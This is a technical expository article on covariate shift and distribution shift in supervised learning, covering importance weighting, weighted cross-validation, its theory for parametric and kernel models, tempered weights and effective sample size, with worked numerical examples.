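# Covariate shift correction and adaptation to non-stationary data in supervised learning

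## What changes between training and test data

Covariate shift correction is a group of statistical methods for training a model on data from one population and using it on another. A hospital may train a diagnostic model on last year's patients and apply it to this year's, or a polling firm may hear mostly from people with free time but want to describe everyone. A model that does well on the first population can do badly on the second. Whether it can be corrected without collecting new labels depends on what has changed between the two populations and what has stayed the same.

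### Training error and test error

In supervised learning a model f takes an input x (the recorded features of a case, which statisticians call covariates) and predicts a label y, such as a diagnosis or a price. A loss function L(y, f(x)) puts a number on each mistake. In classification the usual choice is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. What matters in use is the risk, the expected loss over the distribution P that generates the cases:

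R(f) = E( L(y, f(x)) ), with (x, y) from P.

Under the 0–1 loss this is the probability of a wrong answer. Nobody can compute it, because nobody holds the whole population. The learner can compute the empirical risk, which is the average loss over n labelled examples:

(1/n) × ( L(y₁, f(x₁)) + … + L(yₙ, f(xₙ)) ).

Empirical risk minimisation means choosing the model with the lowest average loss on the training data. The D2L textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* explains that this is done in the hope that the model will also come close to minimising the risk.

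That hope rests on the law of large numbers. If a fixed model errs on 10% of cases from P, its observed error on 1,000 independent examples from P will usually fall within two percentage points of 10%. Training weakens this guarantee because the model was selected for doing well on the training examples, so practitioners check it on held-out examples. But a held-out sample from the training distribution estimates risk only under that distribution. Enlarging the sample makes the estimate more precise but doesn't measure risk under any other distribution. González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023), in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*, describe the premise that training and test cases come independently from the same distribution as the fundamental assumption behind most of machine learning.

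If training and test data come from different distributions and no other assumption relates them, learning is impossible. D2L gives the example of a cat and dog classifier whose test pictures look exactly like the training pictures, but with every label swapped. A model that was right 95% of the time would now be right 5% of the time, and the pictures alone would not reveal the change.

### Covariate shift, label shift and concept shift

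A joint distribution of inputs and labels factors in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) P(y|x) = P(y) P(x|y).

The joint distribution of inputs and labels factors as P(x)P(y|x), which corresponds to drawing an input and then its label, or as P(y)P(x|y), which corresponds to drawing a class and then an input from that class. Both factorings are always valid, but each suggests a different piece to hold fixed when the other changes. In *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) use "dataset shift" for any difference between the training and test joint distributions, and sort the cases by which piece changes.

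| Shift | What changes | What stays the same | Other names in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | the distribution of inputs, P(x) | the labelling rule | population drift |
| Label shift | the class frequencies, P(y) | the inputs within each class | prior probability shift, target shift, global drift |
| Concept shift | the labelling rule | nothing in particular | concept drift, functional relation change |

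A survey that oversamples young people is a simple example of covariate shift. Suppose 70% of people under 35 and 40% of older people favour some policy, and the young make up 60% of respondents but 30% of the population. Support is then 58% in the sample and 49% in the population, even though support within each age group is the same in both. A model that predicts support from age group is accurate for both, while a model that ignores age wrongly predicts 58% for the population. This is purely covariate shift only if age alone determines who responds. Amos Storkey, in Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues' *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*, gives the example of a survey in a railway station, which reaches leisure travellers more readily than busy commuters. If commuters hold different views from leisure travellers of the same age, the relationship between age and support also differs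 between the sample and the population.

Label shift occurs, for example, when a disease becomes more common but its symptoms stay the same. Suppose fever appears in 90% of the sick and 10% of the healthy, and the share of sick people rises from 1% to 10%. By Bayes' rule, a feverish patient's chance of having the disease rises from 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.099), or about 8%, to 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.09), or 50%. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* gives the same reasoning for a pandemic. Label shift therefore changes P(y|x) too, but writers distinguish it from concept shift because the change comes entirely from the class frequencies. Anyone who knows the old and new frequencies can recompute the probability without new labels.

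There is no such shortcut for concept shift. D2L describes a lender who notices that people in Oxford shoes tend to repay and people in sneakers tend to default, and starts to lend on that basis. Applicants learn this and all start buying Oxfords. Suppose the two groups were the same size, and 5% of Oxford buyers and 15% of sneaker buyers used to default. The default rate among Oxford buyers is now 10%, and footwear no longer predicts default because the lender based its decisions on it.

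These terms are used less consistently than the table suggests. Moreno-Torres and colleagues collected published definitions of covariate shift and found that some contradict each other. In one of them, P(y|x) changes. Some writers also use the term for any change in P(x), whether or not P(y|x) also changes.

### Which way the causes run

Whether covariate shift or label shift is the more plausible assumption depends a good deal on whether the input causes the label or the reverse. Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012) call these cases causal and anticausal prediction in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*. They assume that the mechanism that turns a cause into an effect carries no information about how often each cause occurs, so a change in one is no reason to expect a change in the other.

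Storkey's example of causal prediction is predicting a person's risk of lung cancer in five years' time from their recent smoking. A ban on smoking in public places changes how much people smoke, P(x), but not what a given amount of smoking does to a person's lungs. P(y|x) should therefore stay the same, so covariate shift is the natural assumption. With handwritten digits, the label causes the input, because the writer's intention to write a 7 produces the image. If 7s become more frequent, people's handwriting, P(x|y), stays the same, but an ambiguous stroke that could be a 1 or a 7 is now more likely to be a 7. Label shift is the natural assumption in this case.

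The same principle implies that extra unlabelled inputs from the training distribution should not improve an estimate of P(y|x) in causal problems, though they may in anticausal ones. Schölkopf and colleagues found support for this in results from three earlier studies, but they proved no theorems and ran no new experiments. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022) restates the principle and concludes that P(y|x) should be expected to be stable only in the causal direction.

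Moreno-Torres and colleagues go further and define covariate shift so that it can occur only where the input causes the label, though probability theory does not require this. When an input nearly determines its label, as a clear photograph of a cat does, ordinary changes in class frequencies leave P(y|x) close to 0 or 1. The covariate shift assumption then holds quite well, even though the animal caused the picture. D2L treats a change from photographs of cats and dogs to cartoons of them as covariate shift.

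In many problems, the inputs include both causes and effects of the target. A clinic might predict lung disease from smoking (a cause) and cough recordings (an effect). *Semi-Generative Modelling* (2018) argues that covariate shift can hold in such problems if the change of setting acts on the causes, but not if it acts directly on the effects. If a second clinic uses a more sensitive microphone, the same recording corresponds to a different probability of disease, so P(y|x) changes.

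### When a cause goes unrecorded

The type of shift depends on which variables the dataset records, as well as on what changed in the world. *Robustness to Spurious Correlations via Human Annotations* (Srivastava, Hashimoto and Liang, 2020) describes a model that predicts heart disease from obesity. The model is trained on the general population and then used at a rehabilitation centre full of smokers, who are often thin but still have a high risk of heart disease.

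An invented example shows the effect. Suppose heart disease affects 20% of obese non-smokers, 5% of other non-smokers, and 30% of smokers of any weight. Suppose also that 40% of non-smokers and 10% of smokers are obese. These rates are the same everywhere, but smokers make up 10% of the training population and 80% of the people at the centre.

| Group | Heart disease, training population | Heart disease, rehabilitation centre |
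|---|---|---|
| Obese non-smokers | 20% | 20% |
| Other non-smokers | 5% | 5% |
| Smokers | 30% | 30% |
| All obese people | 20.3% | 25.0% |
| Everyone else | 8.6% | 26.4% |

When obesity is the only input, this is a concept shift, because obesity more than doubled the risk in the training data but goes with a slightly lower risk at the centre. When smoking is added as an input, the same change is a covariate shift, because the rate for each combination of weight and smoking is the same in both places. Srivastava and colleagues tried to recover such missing variables by asking crowd workers for additional reasons why an input might lead to its label, and then trained models to withstand shifts in those reasons. They report gains of 5–10% on recognising digits under an unrecorded rotation and 1.5–5% on data about police stops in New York.

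Reweighting the training inputs cannot make up for a variable missing from the data. Dharmakeerthi, Hur and Liang (2024), in *Learning When the Concept Shifts*, show this for a linear model in which an unobserved variable e drives both input and label. In one dimension, let x = e + w and y = x + e + u, where e, w and u are independent Gaussian variables with mean zero and w has variance 1. The best prediction of y from x is a line with slope 1 + v/(v + 1), where v is the variance of e. If v is 1 in training and 4 at test time, the right slope moves from 1.5 to 1.8. But the training data follow the line of slope 1.5 in every region, so reweighting them still gives a slope of 1.5.

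*When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) describes what happens when the distribution of a hidden variable changes. If the variable affects only the inputs, and the inputs affect the label, the result is covariate shift. If it affects only the label, and the label affects the inputs, the result is label shift. If it affects both directly, the inputs, the class frequencies and the labelling rule can all change at once. Recording more variables is a good remedy when the cause of a shift is unrecorded, but it doesn't solve every problem. The cough recordings, for example, did harm because they were included in the data.

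### What the learner has to work with

Methods for handling distribution shift depend heavily on assumptions because labels from the test distribution are usually missing. When only labelled training data is available, a learner can prepare only for anticipated shifts, for instance by minimising the worst loss over a chosen set of possible test distributions.

More often the learner also has unlabelled test inputs, such as data on this month's patients who have not yet been diagnosed. Tasche calls this setting unsupervised domain adaptation. Inputs and labels are both available in training, but test labels are unavailable or delayed. Unlabelled inputs can show that P(x) has changed, but not why. In the fever example, the share of feverish patients rises from 10.8% to 18%. A clinic that assumes label shift solves 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.18 for the share of sick people p, gets 10%, and raises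 the chance of disease given fever from 8% to 50%. A clinic that assumes covariate shift keeps that chance at 8% and estimates that about 1.6% of people are sick. Both assumptions fit the new inputs equally well, so the clinics would need labels to find out which is right.

In a third setting, the labels arrive late. A lender may learn who defaulted after a year, while a trader learns the next day whether a price prediction was right. In online learning, the model makes a prediction, receives the true label and updates, one case at a time. Late labels allow a direct check on P(y|x), but the model uses an outdated rule until they arrive. If the process is non-stationary (its distribution changes over time), even the newest labels reflect the recent past.

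### Origins and premises

Survey statisticians encountered the problem early because some groups are often more likely than others to enter their samples. In econometrics, James Heckman proposed a solution in 1974 to sample selection bias, which occurs when the chance of entering the sample depends on the outcome. He modelled outcome and selection jointly, using linear equations with Gaussian errors. Hidetoshi Shimodaira introduced the term covariate shift in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000), which connects an estimation method from sample surveys with the general prediction problem.

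The standard correction, importance weighting, multiplies each training example's loss by the test density of its input divided by the training density. It requires the labelling rule to be the same in both distributions, because weighting changes how much each example counts but leaves its label as it was under the training rule.

Correcting for covariate shift also requires overlap, meaning that inputs that occur at test time must have positive density in training. *Dive into Deep Learning* describes a startup that was developing a blood test for a disease of older men. Healthy older men were hard to recruit, so the company took its healthy samples from university students. A classifier could separate the two groups almost perfectly by age, hormones or diet, and reweighting could not fix this because the sample contained no healthy older men. Without overlap, assuming that the labelling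 rule stays the same helps little. Shai Ben-David, in a comment in Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues' collection, imagines a training sample in which every label is 1 and a test sample in which every label is 0. One fixed rule is consistent with both if the samples come from different regions, so he also wants an explicit restriction on the possible rules, for example that they are close to linear.

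The training and test input densities are unknown, so the learner must be able to estimate the weights from finite samples. The weights must also change the fitted model. Shimodaira found that, in large samples, weighting by the density ratio is the best choice when the model is misspecified (no setting of its parameters reproduces the true relation between inputs and labels). If the model is correct, unweighted fitting is optimal.

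## Weighting training examples, and when a model needs it

Importance weighting rests on a short calculation. Let p_train(x) and p_test(x) be the densities of the inputs in training and at test time, so that the importance weight is w(x) = p_test(x) / p_train(x). For a fixed model f, the test risk is the loss averaged over test inputs and their labels:

R_test(f) = ∫∫ L(y, f(x)) P(y|x) p_test(x) dy dx.

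Replacing p_test(x) with w(x) p_train(x) gives

R_test(f) = ∫∫ w(x) L(y, f(x)) P(y|x) p_train(x) dy dx = E_train( w(x) L(y, f(x)) ).

This is an expectation over the training distribution, so the learner can estimate it from n labelled training examples:

(1/n) × ( w(x₁) L(y₁, f(x₁)) + … + w(xₙ) L(yₙ, f(xₙ)) ).

The derivation uses each premise of the correction at a specific step. *Lecture 3* of a short course on transfer learning (Feng and Tian, 2024) starts from the ratio of the joint densities, which factors into w(x) and the ratio of the labelling rules, P_test(y|x) / P_train(y|x). Under covariate shift the second factor is 1 and drops out. If the labelling rule has changed, that factor stays in the formula, and the learner would need test labels to estimate it. Overlap is needed because w(x) divides by p_train(x), so it is undefined for an input that occurs at test time but never in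 training. The last formula also requires the learner to know w(x) at every training input. The identity puts no condition on the loss or the model.

Suppose 80% of the training population is young and 20% is old, and the test population is the reverse. A model errs on 10% of the young and 30% of the old. In a training sample of 1,000, it makes about 80 errors on the 800 young and 60 on the 200 old, an error rate of 14%. On the test population, its error rate is 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 30% = 26%. The weights are 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 for the young and 0.8/0.2 = 4 for the old, so the weighted error count in the training sample is 80 × 0.25 + 60 × 4 = 260 out of 1,000, or 26%.

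In the same example, the weighted estimate is too low when a premise fails. If the labelling rule for old people has changed and the model is now wrong on 40% of them, the true test error is 34%, but the weighted estimate is still 26%. If the training sample contains no old people at all, every young person has weight 0.2 and the weighted estimate is 2%, because the sum leaves out four fifths of the test population. The second failure, unlike the first, shows up in the weights, which should average 1 over the training distribution but here average 0.2.

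### Choosing between models

Practitioners use error estimates to choose between models, so the correction is useful even to someone who never trains with weights. A rival model that errs on 18% of the young and 20% of the old has a training error of 18.4%, worse than the original model's 14%, but a test error of 19.6%, better than the original's 26%. Without the correction, a comparison on held-out training data would favor the original model, even though it does worse on the test data.

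Cross-validation, the usual way to make such comparisons, has this flaw. It splits the training data into k parts (folds), trains a model on all but one of them, measures the loss on the fold left out, and averages over the folds. The average estimates risk under the training distribution. Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller (2007), in *Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation*, multiply each held-out loss by its importance weight. The score for fold j becomes the average of

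w(x) L(y, f_j(x))

over the examples in that fold, where f_j is the model trained on the other folds.

Their proof covers the version in which each fold holds one example. Since f_j was trained without example j, it is a fixed model with respect to that example, and the identity applies. On average over training sets, the score equals the test risk of a model trained on n − 1 examples. The proof holds for any loss, model class and training method, provided the weights are known and finite. Sugiyama and colleagues add that the same method works under label shift if each example's weight is the test frequency of its class divided by the class's training frequency.

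In one of their experiments, ordinary cross-validation chose much worse models than weighted cross-validation. They fitted straight lines to 150 noisy examples of a wave-shaped curve, with training inputs centred on 1 and test inputs centred on 2. Each method chose from eleven lines, fitted with weighting that ranged from none to full. Over 1,000 repetitions, the mean squared test error was 0.077 for the lines picked by weighted cross-validation and 0.356 for those picked by ordinary cross-validation. Choosing lines by the test error itself gave 0.069. Ordinary cross-validation tends to pick lines with little or no weighting because it estimates training risk, which the unweighted line minimises. Results were similar when they estimated the input densities from data.

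The gains were much smaller on recordings from brain-computer interfaces, which turn electrical activity at the scalp into commands. Sugiyama and colleagues used 14 data sets from five people, with training and test data from separate sessions. Compared with no weighting, weighted cross-validation led to a better classifier on five data sets and a worse classifier on one. Compared with ordinary cross-validation, it did better on three data sets, by 0.6 to 1.3 percentage points, and tied on the rest. Each data set had between 30 and 126 test samples, so differences this small are weak evidence. The weighted cross-validation score is right on average but can vary a lot from sample to sample, especially when a few weights are large. Nobody had proved that it selects good models.

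### When weights change the fitted model

Weighted training chooses the model with the lowest weighted average loss. Whether this model differs from the one chosen without weights depends on what the model class can express.

Suppose the true relation is y = x², without noise, and the learner fits a straight line. Training inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and test inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 1 and variance 0.25. The parabola is symmetric about the centre of the training inputs, so the best training line is flat, at y = 1. Its mean squared error on the test inputs is 1.1875. The best line for the test inputs is 2x − 0.75, with an error of 0.125. Given enough data, weighted fitting finds this line. The weight is about 3.3 at x = 1 and about 0.001 at x = −1, so the examples on the left have little effect on the fit. The new line fits the training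 population worse than the constant does, with an error of 9.06 compared with 2.

If the learner adds a squared term to the model, the curve y = x² fits every example exactly. That curve has zero loss under any weights, so weighted and unweighted fitting give the same result.

Unnecessary weights do harm when the labels are noisy. If the inputs stay the same but the true relation is a straight line plus noise of variance σ², then in large samples the unweighted line's test error exceeds the lowest possible value by about 2.25σ²/n, and the weighted line's by about 4.43σ²/n. Both converge to the true line, but weighting discounts many of the examples, so the learner needs about twice as many to reach the same accuracy.

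### Theory for parametric models

A well-specified model needs no weights because one setting of its parameters is best at every input. Feng and Tian give a short proof for maximum likelihood, where the loss is the negative log of the probability the model assigns to the observed label. At any input x, the expected loss of a parameter θ exceeds that of the true parameter θ* by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their predicted label distributions, which is never negative. So θ* has the lowest expected loss at every input, and therefore under the training distribution, the test distribution and any other mix of inputs. The training data must still be varied enough to identify θ*. For example, when fitting a line, many lines would fit equally well if every training input were the same.

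A misspecified model has no single parameter value that is best for every input distribution. A line that follows a parabola closely near x = 1 misses it near x = −1, and which error matters more depends on the input distribution. This is why the best weights in Shimodaira's large-sample result depend on whether the model is correct. In *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, he also found that the best weights for moderate samples lie between uniform weights and the density ratio, and proposed an information criterion for choosing them.

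Shimodaira compared only weighted versions of maximum likelihood, and only in the limit of large samples. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, asked whether some cleverer method could beat the unweighted fit with a finite sample. They proved that for a broad range of well-specified parametric models, none can do so by more than a constant factor. Once n is large enough, the excess risk of unweighted maximum likelihood (its test risk minus that of the true parameter) is at most of order

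Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹) / n,

apart from a logarithmic factor. They also proved a matching lower bound on the worst-case error of every method, which statisticians call a minimax bound. It applies even to a method that knows both input distributions exactly.

The Fisher information matrices I_S and I_T measure how sharply the expected loss curves upwards around the true parameter, averaged over training inputs (I_S) and over test inputs (I_T). I_S⁻¹ is large in directions where the training data leave the parameter uncertain, and I_T is large in directions where an error in the parameter greatly increases the test loss. The trace of their product multiplies this uncertainty by the effect on test loss and sums over all directions, so a shift is hard when test predictions depend on the aspects of the parameter that are least certain from the training data.

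For linear regression, the trace equals |α|² + s²d if the d training inputs are independent standard normal variables and the test inputs have mean vector α and variance s² each. With ten inputs and no shift, the trace is 10. Moving the centre of the test inputs ten units away raises it to 110, and the learner then needs about eleven times as many examples for the same excess risk. Weighting cannot remove the need for these extra examples. The 2.25 in the straight-line example above is the same trace for a line with an intercept, and it would be 2 without a shift.

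Ge and colleagues also analysed weighted maximum likelihood. Their bound contains a different trace, which is 4.43 in the straight-line example and is never smaller than the unweighted one when the model is well specified. Unlike the unweighted result, the bound also requires a limit on the density ratio. They showed that when the model is misspecified, unweighted fitting can converge to the wrong parameter while weighted fitting converges to the right one. They also constructed a misspecified case in which no method improves on the weighted fit by more than a constant factor. This optimality result is much narrower than the one for well-specified models because it covers only specially chosen distributions and model classes.

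### Theory for flexible models

The results for parametric models assume a limited number of parameters and a sample large enough to estimate them all. Kernel ridge regression instead fits a function from a space that may have infinitely many dimensions, minimising the squared error plus a penalty on the function's norm, which measures roughness. The model is well specified if the true function belongs to the space.

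*Optimally tackling covariate shift in RKHS-based nonparametric regression* (Ma, Pathak and Wainwright, 2022) studies this well-specified case. If the density ratio never exceeds some number B, unweighted kernel ridge regression has the best possible worst-case error rate, up to logarithmic factors. The learner must weaken the penalty as B grows, but doesn't need to know anything else about the ratio. The error depends on B and the number of training examples, n, only through n/B, so a ratio as high as 10 can raise the error as much as losing nine tenths of the data.

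Some unweighted methods do worse. Ma and colleagues also studied a method that picks the best fit among all functions whose norm is no greater than the true function's. This method is optimal without a shift. Under covariate shift, they constructed problems in which B grows in proportion to n^(2/3) and the method's worst-case error never shrinks towards zero. On the same problems, the error of unweighted ridge regression shrinks as n^(−2/9), because ridge regression allows estimates much rougher than the true function. The first method fails because of its hard limit on the norm, since unweighted ridge regression is close to optimal, although Ge and colleagues cite the result as a proof that maximum likelihood is suboptimal in kernel spaces.

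Weights can still help a well-specified kernel model when the density ratio is unbounded, which can happen even under very slight shifts. If training inputs are normal with variance 0.9 and test inputs are normal with variance 1, the ratio grows without limit as x moves away from zero, although it is still only about 1.6 at x = 3. Ma and colleagues assume that the average of w(x)² over the training distribution is at most some finite V². They reduce any weight above √(nV²) to that value and prove that ridge regression with these truncated weights is again optimal up to logarithmic factors. Their argument for the unweighted method relies on the limit B and does not carry over, but they did not prove that the unweighted method fails.

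Weights can matter even for a well-specified model, which as a rule needs none, because the penalty biases the estimate in any finite sample and weights change where it does so. According to *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues, 2023), an example with weight w(x) behaves like one whose own penalty has been divided by w(x). Examples from regions that are common at test time therefore have more influence on the fit.

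Gogolashvili and colleagues focused mainly on misspecified kernel models, which earlier work had neglected, and showed that they behave like the straight-line example. As the sample grows, the unweighted estimate converges to the function in the model's function space that best approximates the truth on training inputs, and the weighted estimate converges to the best approximation on test inputs. Other weights lead to the best approximation for whatever input distribution they imply. When the true function is in the space, all of these limits coincide, which agrees with the finding that unweighted fitting is enough in large samples.

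Their result applies to spaces that cannot approximate the true function arbitrarily well, such as those of polynomial kernels or of kernels built from a fixed number of random features. The space of a Gaussian kernel can approximate any reasonable function as closely as desired, so no permanent gap remains. In *Spectral Algorithms in Misspecified Regression*, Liu and Guo (2025) prove that weighted kernel methods converge to the true function even when it is too rough to belong to the space, at a rate that depends on its roughness and on how heavy the upper tail of the weights is. These theorems describe weighted estimates and do not show that an unweighted one would do worse.

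### Are large models approximately well specified?

Ge and colleagues argue that theory for well-specified models is becoming more relevant, because modern models have so many parameters that they are "approximately" well specified. Gogolashvili and colleagues make a similar suggestion to explain why very large models have often performed well under covariate shift in experiments. A bigger model can come closer to the true relation, so it has less need to trade accuracy in one region for accuracy in another. If this is right, many current models no longer need importance weighting.

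A larger shift requires a better approximation. If w(x) is at most B, the identity implies that the test average of any squared error is at most B times its training average. Suppose a model's predictions differ from the true relation by a mean squared distance of 0.001 on training inputs. With B = 4, the distance on test inputs is at most 0.004, so weighting could gain very little. With B = 1,000, it could be as large as 1, because a model with a low average error on training inputs may still be badly wrong in a region that was rare in training and is common at test time.

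Whether a model needs weighting also depends on the amount of data, because a model can be close enough to the truth for a small data set but too far from it for a large one. In the earlier straight-line example, with the same input distributions, suppose the true relation is y = x + cx² plus noise of variance 1. The unweighted line has a lasting error from the neglected curvature, while the weighted line has a larger random error that shrinks as data accumulate. Full weighting becomes the better choice at about 190 examples when c = 0.1, but only at about 20,000 when c = 0.01.

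The theorem of Ge and colleagues does not cover the large models they mention. It requires the sample size to exceed a polynomial in the number of parameters d. In their logistic regression example, this threshold grows as d⁴, which is 10¹² for a thousand parameters, though they acknowledge it may be higher than necessary. The theorem also assumes that the Fisher information matrix is invertible and, in its main form, that the training loss has a single minimum. A network with more parameters than training examples usually satisfies neither condition. Example weights may have no effect on such networks for a separate reason, which is that the networks can fit every training label exactly.

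The claim is therefore plausible when the shift is mild and the relation is smooth, but a model's parameter count alone does not establish it. Someone who has the weights can compare the weighted and unweighted fits using importance-weighted cross-validation, which does not assume that either model is correct.

### Tempered weights and model averaging

The learner does not have to choose between full weighting and none. A common compromise raises each weight to a power λ between 0 and 1 and minimises the average of

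w(x)^λ L(y, f(x)).

With λ = 0 every example counts equally, and with λ = 1 the weights are the density ratios. Values in between draw all weights towards 1. In the example of the young and the old, λ = 0.5 turns the weights 0.25 and 4 into 0.5 and 2. The learner then fits the model as though the population were half young and half old, which matches neither the training nor the test population.

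Partial weighting can achieve most of the correction. For the straight line fitted to y = x², λ = 0.5 gives the line 1.6x − 0.24, which has a test error of 0.177. That error is 95% of the way from the unweighted error of 1.1875 to the fully weighted error of 0.125.

Zhang, Xie and Zhang (2026), in *Handling covariate shift by model averaging*, derived the large-sample distribution of the tempered estimate for linear models. It is centred on the best fit to the training distribution reweighted by w(x)^λ. If the model is misspecified, this is generally the best fit to the test distribution only when λ = 1. The variance involves averages of w(x)^(2λ), which tend to increase with λ. The table applies their formula to y = x + 0.1x² plus noise of variance 1, with the same inputs as before, and shows how much a fitted line's test error is expected to exceed that of the best possible line.

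| Training examples | λ = 0 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.059 | 0.065 | 0.089 |
| 200 | 0.023 | 0.017 | 0.022 |
| 10,000 | 0.0109 | 0.0008 | 0.0004 |

The unweighted line is best with 50 examples, where random error dominates, and full weighting is best with 10,000, where error from the curvature dominates. With 200, the intermediate exponent beats both, consistent with Shimodaira's finding for moderate samples. The best exponent also depends on the noise, the curvature and the shift, which the learner rarely knows. Importance-weighted cross-validation is one way to choose it. The eleven lines in the experiment by Sugiyama and colleagues were fits with λ = 0, 0.1, ..., 1.

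Zhang and colleagues fit a linear model for each value of the exponent λ on a grid and average the coefficients, rather than choosing a single exponent. They use the fully weighted fit as a reference for setting each model's share in the average, because it is roughly unbiased for the best test coefficients, though noisy. They choose the shares that minimise the squared difference between the averaged predictions and the reference predictions on unlabelled test inputs, plus a penalty for high variance. Without the penalty, this procedure would always select the fully weighted fit, because the squared difference would then be zero.

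When the linear model is misspecified, the method's excess test error approaches that of the best possible average of the candidates. When the model is correct and the penalty grows with the sample size, the average concentrates on candidates with exponents near 0, so the procedure stops weighting the training examples even if the user doesn't know that the model is correct. These guarantees assume squared error, a fixed number of coefficients, a bounded density ratio and sufficiently accurate estimates of the weights.

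In simulations with a linear model that omitted cubic and interaction terms, the averaging method was competitive throughout. Unweighted least squares did well when labels were noisy and samples small, and fits with larger exponents did relatively better as the noise fell. Zhang and colleagues also predicted birth weight from American birth records, training on 50 to 200 labelled records from 2016 and testing on records from 2024. Averaging with a growing penalty came closest to the best method in each repetition, at every sample size. Its advantage was small. With 200 training records, its mean squared error was about 0.0004 squared kilograms lower than that of unweighted least squares, which would be a reduction of roughly a quarter of one per cent for a model with a typical error of 400 grams. At all four sample sizes, full importance weighting did worse than no weighting. The relation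 between the recorded variables and birth weight may also have changed in those eight years, in which case weights could correct only part of the mismatch.

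## Large weights and missing overlap

Importance-weighted error estimates are correct on average over all possible training samples, but a learner has only one sample. Suppose training inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, test inputs follow one with mean 3 and variance 1, and a model is wrong on every input. The weighted estimate of its error rate is unbiased, so it averages 100% over many samples. But in about a quarter of samples of 1,000 training examples, no input exceeds 3, the centre of the test distribution, and the estimate then averages about 50%. Very rare samples with much larger estimates bring the overall average up to 100%. A single input at 4.5 has a weight of about 8,100, which adds about 810 percentage points to the estimate.

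### Effective sample size

The usual measure of this loss of precision is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted examples that would give an estimate about as precise as the weighted sample. It is the number of examples divided by the mean squared weight:

n / E_train( w(x)² ).

Since the weights average 1, the mean squared weight is 1 plus their variance. The effective sample size is therefore n when the weights are equal and falls as their variance grows.

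The formula comes from comparing the variance of the weighted estimate with that of a plain average over labelled test examples. Let R be the model's test risk and L its loss on an example. If the learner divides the weighted losses by the sum of the weights, the large-sample variance of the estimate is E_train( w²(L − R)² ) / n, as Agapiou, Papaspiliopoulos and colleagues (2015) show in *Importance Sampling*. This equals E_test( w(L − R)² ) / n. If w and (L − R)² are uncorrelated on test data, the expectation equals E_train(w²) times the variance of the loss on test data. The estimate then has the same variance as a plain average over n / E_train(w²) labelled test examples.

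In the example of the young and the old, 80% of the training population has weight 0.25 and 20% has weight 4. The mean squared weight is 0.8 × 0.0625 + 0.2 × 16 = 3.25, so 1,000 examples count as about 308. For the model that errs on 10% of the young and 30% of the old, the exact figure is 282, because the heavily weighted group also has more variable losses.

Suppose the training inputs are normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and the test inputs are normal with mean m and variance 1. The weight at x is then exp(mx − m²/2), and the mean squared weight over the training distribution is exp(m²).

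| Shift | Mean squared weight | 1,000 examples count as |
|---|---|---|
| One input, m = 0.5 | 1.28 | 779 |
| One input, m = 1 | 2.72 | 368 |
| One input, m = 2 | 54.6 | 18 |
| 20 independent inputs, m = 0.5 in each | 148 | 7 |

The last row shows why weighting is hard with many inputs. Each input shifts only slightly, but the mean squared weights of independent inputs multiply, so a value of 1.28 for one input becomes 1.28²⁰ for 20. Agapiou and colleagues point out that a large number of inputs is not a problem by itself. If only one of the 20 inputs shifts by 0.5, the learner still has 779 effective examples.

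In practice, people compute the effective sample size from the weights in the sample, as (w₁ + … + wₙ)² / (w₁² + … + wₙ²). This formula tends to give too high a value when the shift is large. With m = 2, half of the mean squared weight comes from inputs above 4, but only about 3% of samples of 1,000 contain such an input. Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, tested the formula on shifted normal distributions like these. It overestimated the true figure at every sample size they tried, and the error grew with the shift. The formula also can't give a value below 1, even when the variance of the estimate is infinite.

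Elvira and colleagues also object that the formula doesn't depend on the quantity being estimated. With no shift, every weight is 1 and the formula counts 1,000 examples as 1,000, but those examples will usually include no mistakes by a model that errs once in 10,000 cases. A low value doesn't prove that an estimate is poor either. When the training inputs are more spread out than the test inputs, a weighted sample can estimate some averages better than a test sample of the same size.

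The effective sample size also measures only what weighting costs. A well-specified model fitted without weights still learns from all 1,000 examples.

### Error bounds and the Rényi divergence

Cortes, Mansour and Mohri (2010), in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, showed that the mean squared weight also limits how far the weighted training error can stray from the test error. They express it through the Rényi divergence, a family of measures of how much two distributions differ. The member of order 2 is

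D₂ = log₂ E_train( w(x)² ),

so the mean squared weight is d₂ = 2^D₂. Order 1 gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and in the limit of infinite order the same conversion gives the largest weight, M.

Their first bounds assume that M is finite and that the learner knows the weights exactly. For a fixed model with losses between 0 and 1, the test risk exceeds the weighted training error by at most

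2M log(1/δ) / (3n) + √( 2 d₂ log(1/δ) / n )

with probability at least 1 − δ. For a finite set of models, the logarithm of their number is added to log(1/δ). The largest weight appears only in the first term, which shrinks quickly as n grows. With 1,000 examples, M = 4, d₂ = 3.25 and δ = 0.05, the margin is about 0.15. If the largest weight were 100 and d₂ stayed the same, it would be 0.34. A simpler bound that uses only the largest weight would then give 4.3, which is useless for an error rate.

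Weights often have no upper bound, as with the normal distributions of variance 0.9 and 1 in the previous section. In *Notes on "Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting"*, Cosma Shalizi (2012) points out that the huge weights belong to inputs that rarely occur under either distribution. For two normal distributions with variance 1 whose means differ by 0.05, the mean squared weight is only 1.0025. Weights can also be unbounded on a finite interval. In *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation*, Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026) take uniform training inputs between 0 and 1 and a test density of −log(x). The weight goes to infinity at 0, but the mean squared weight is 2, so the effective sample size falls only by half.

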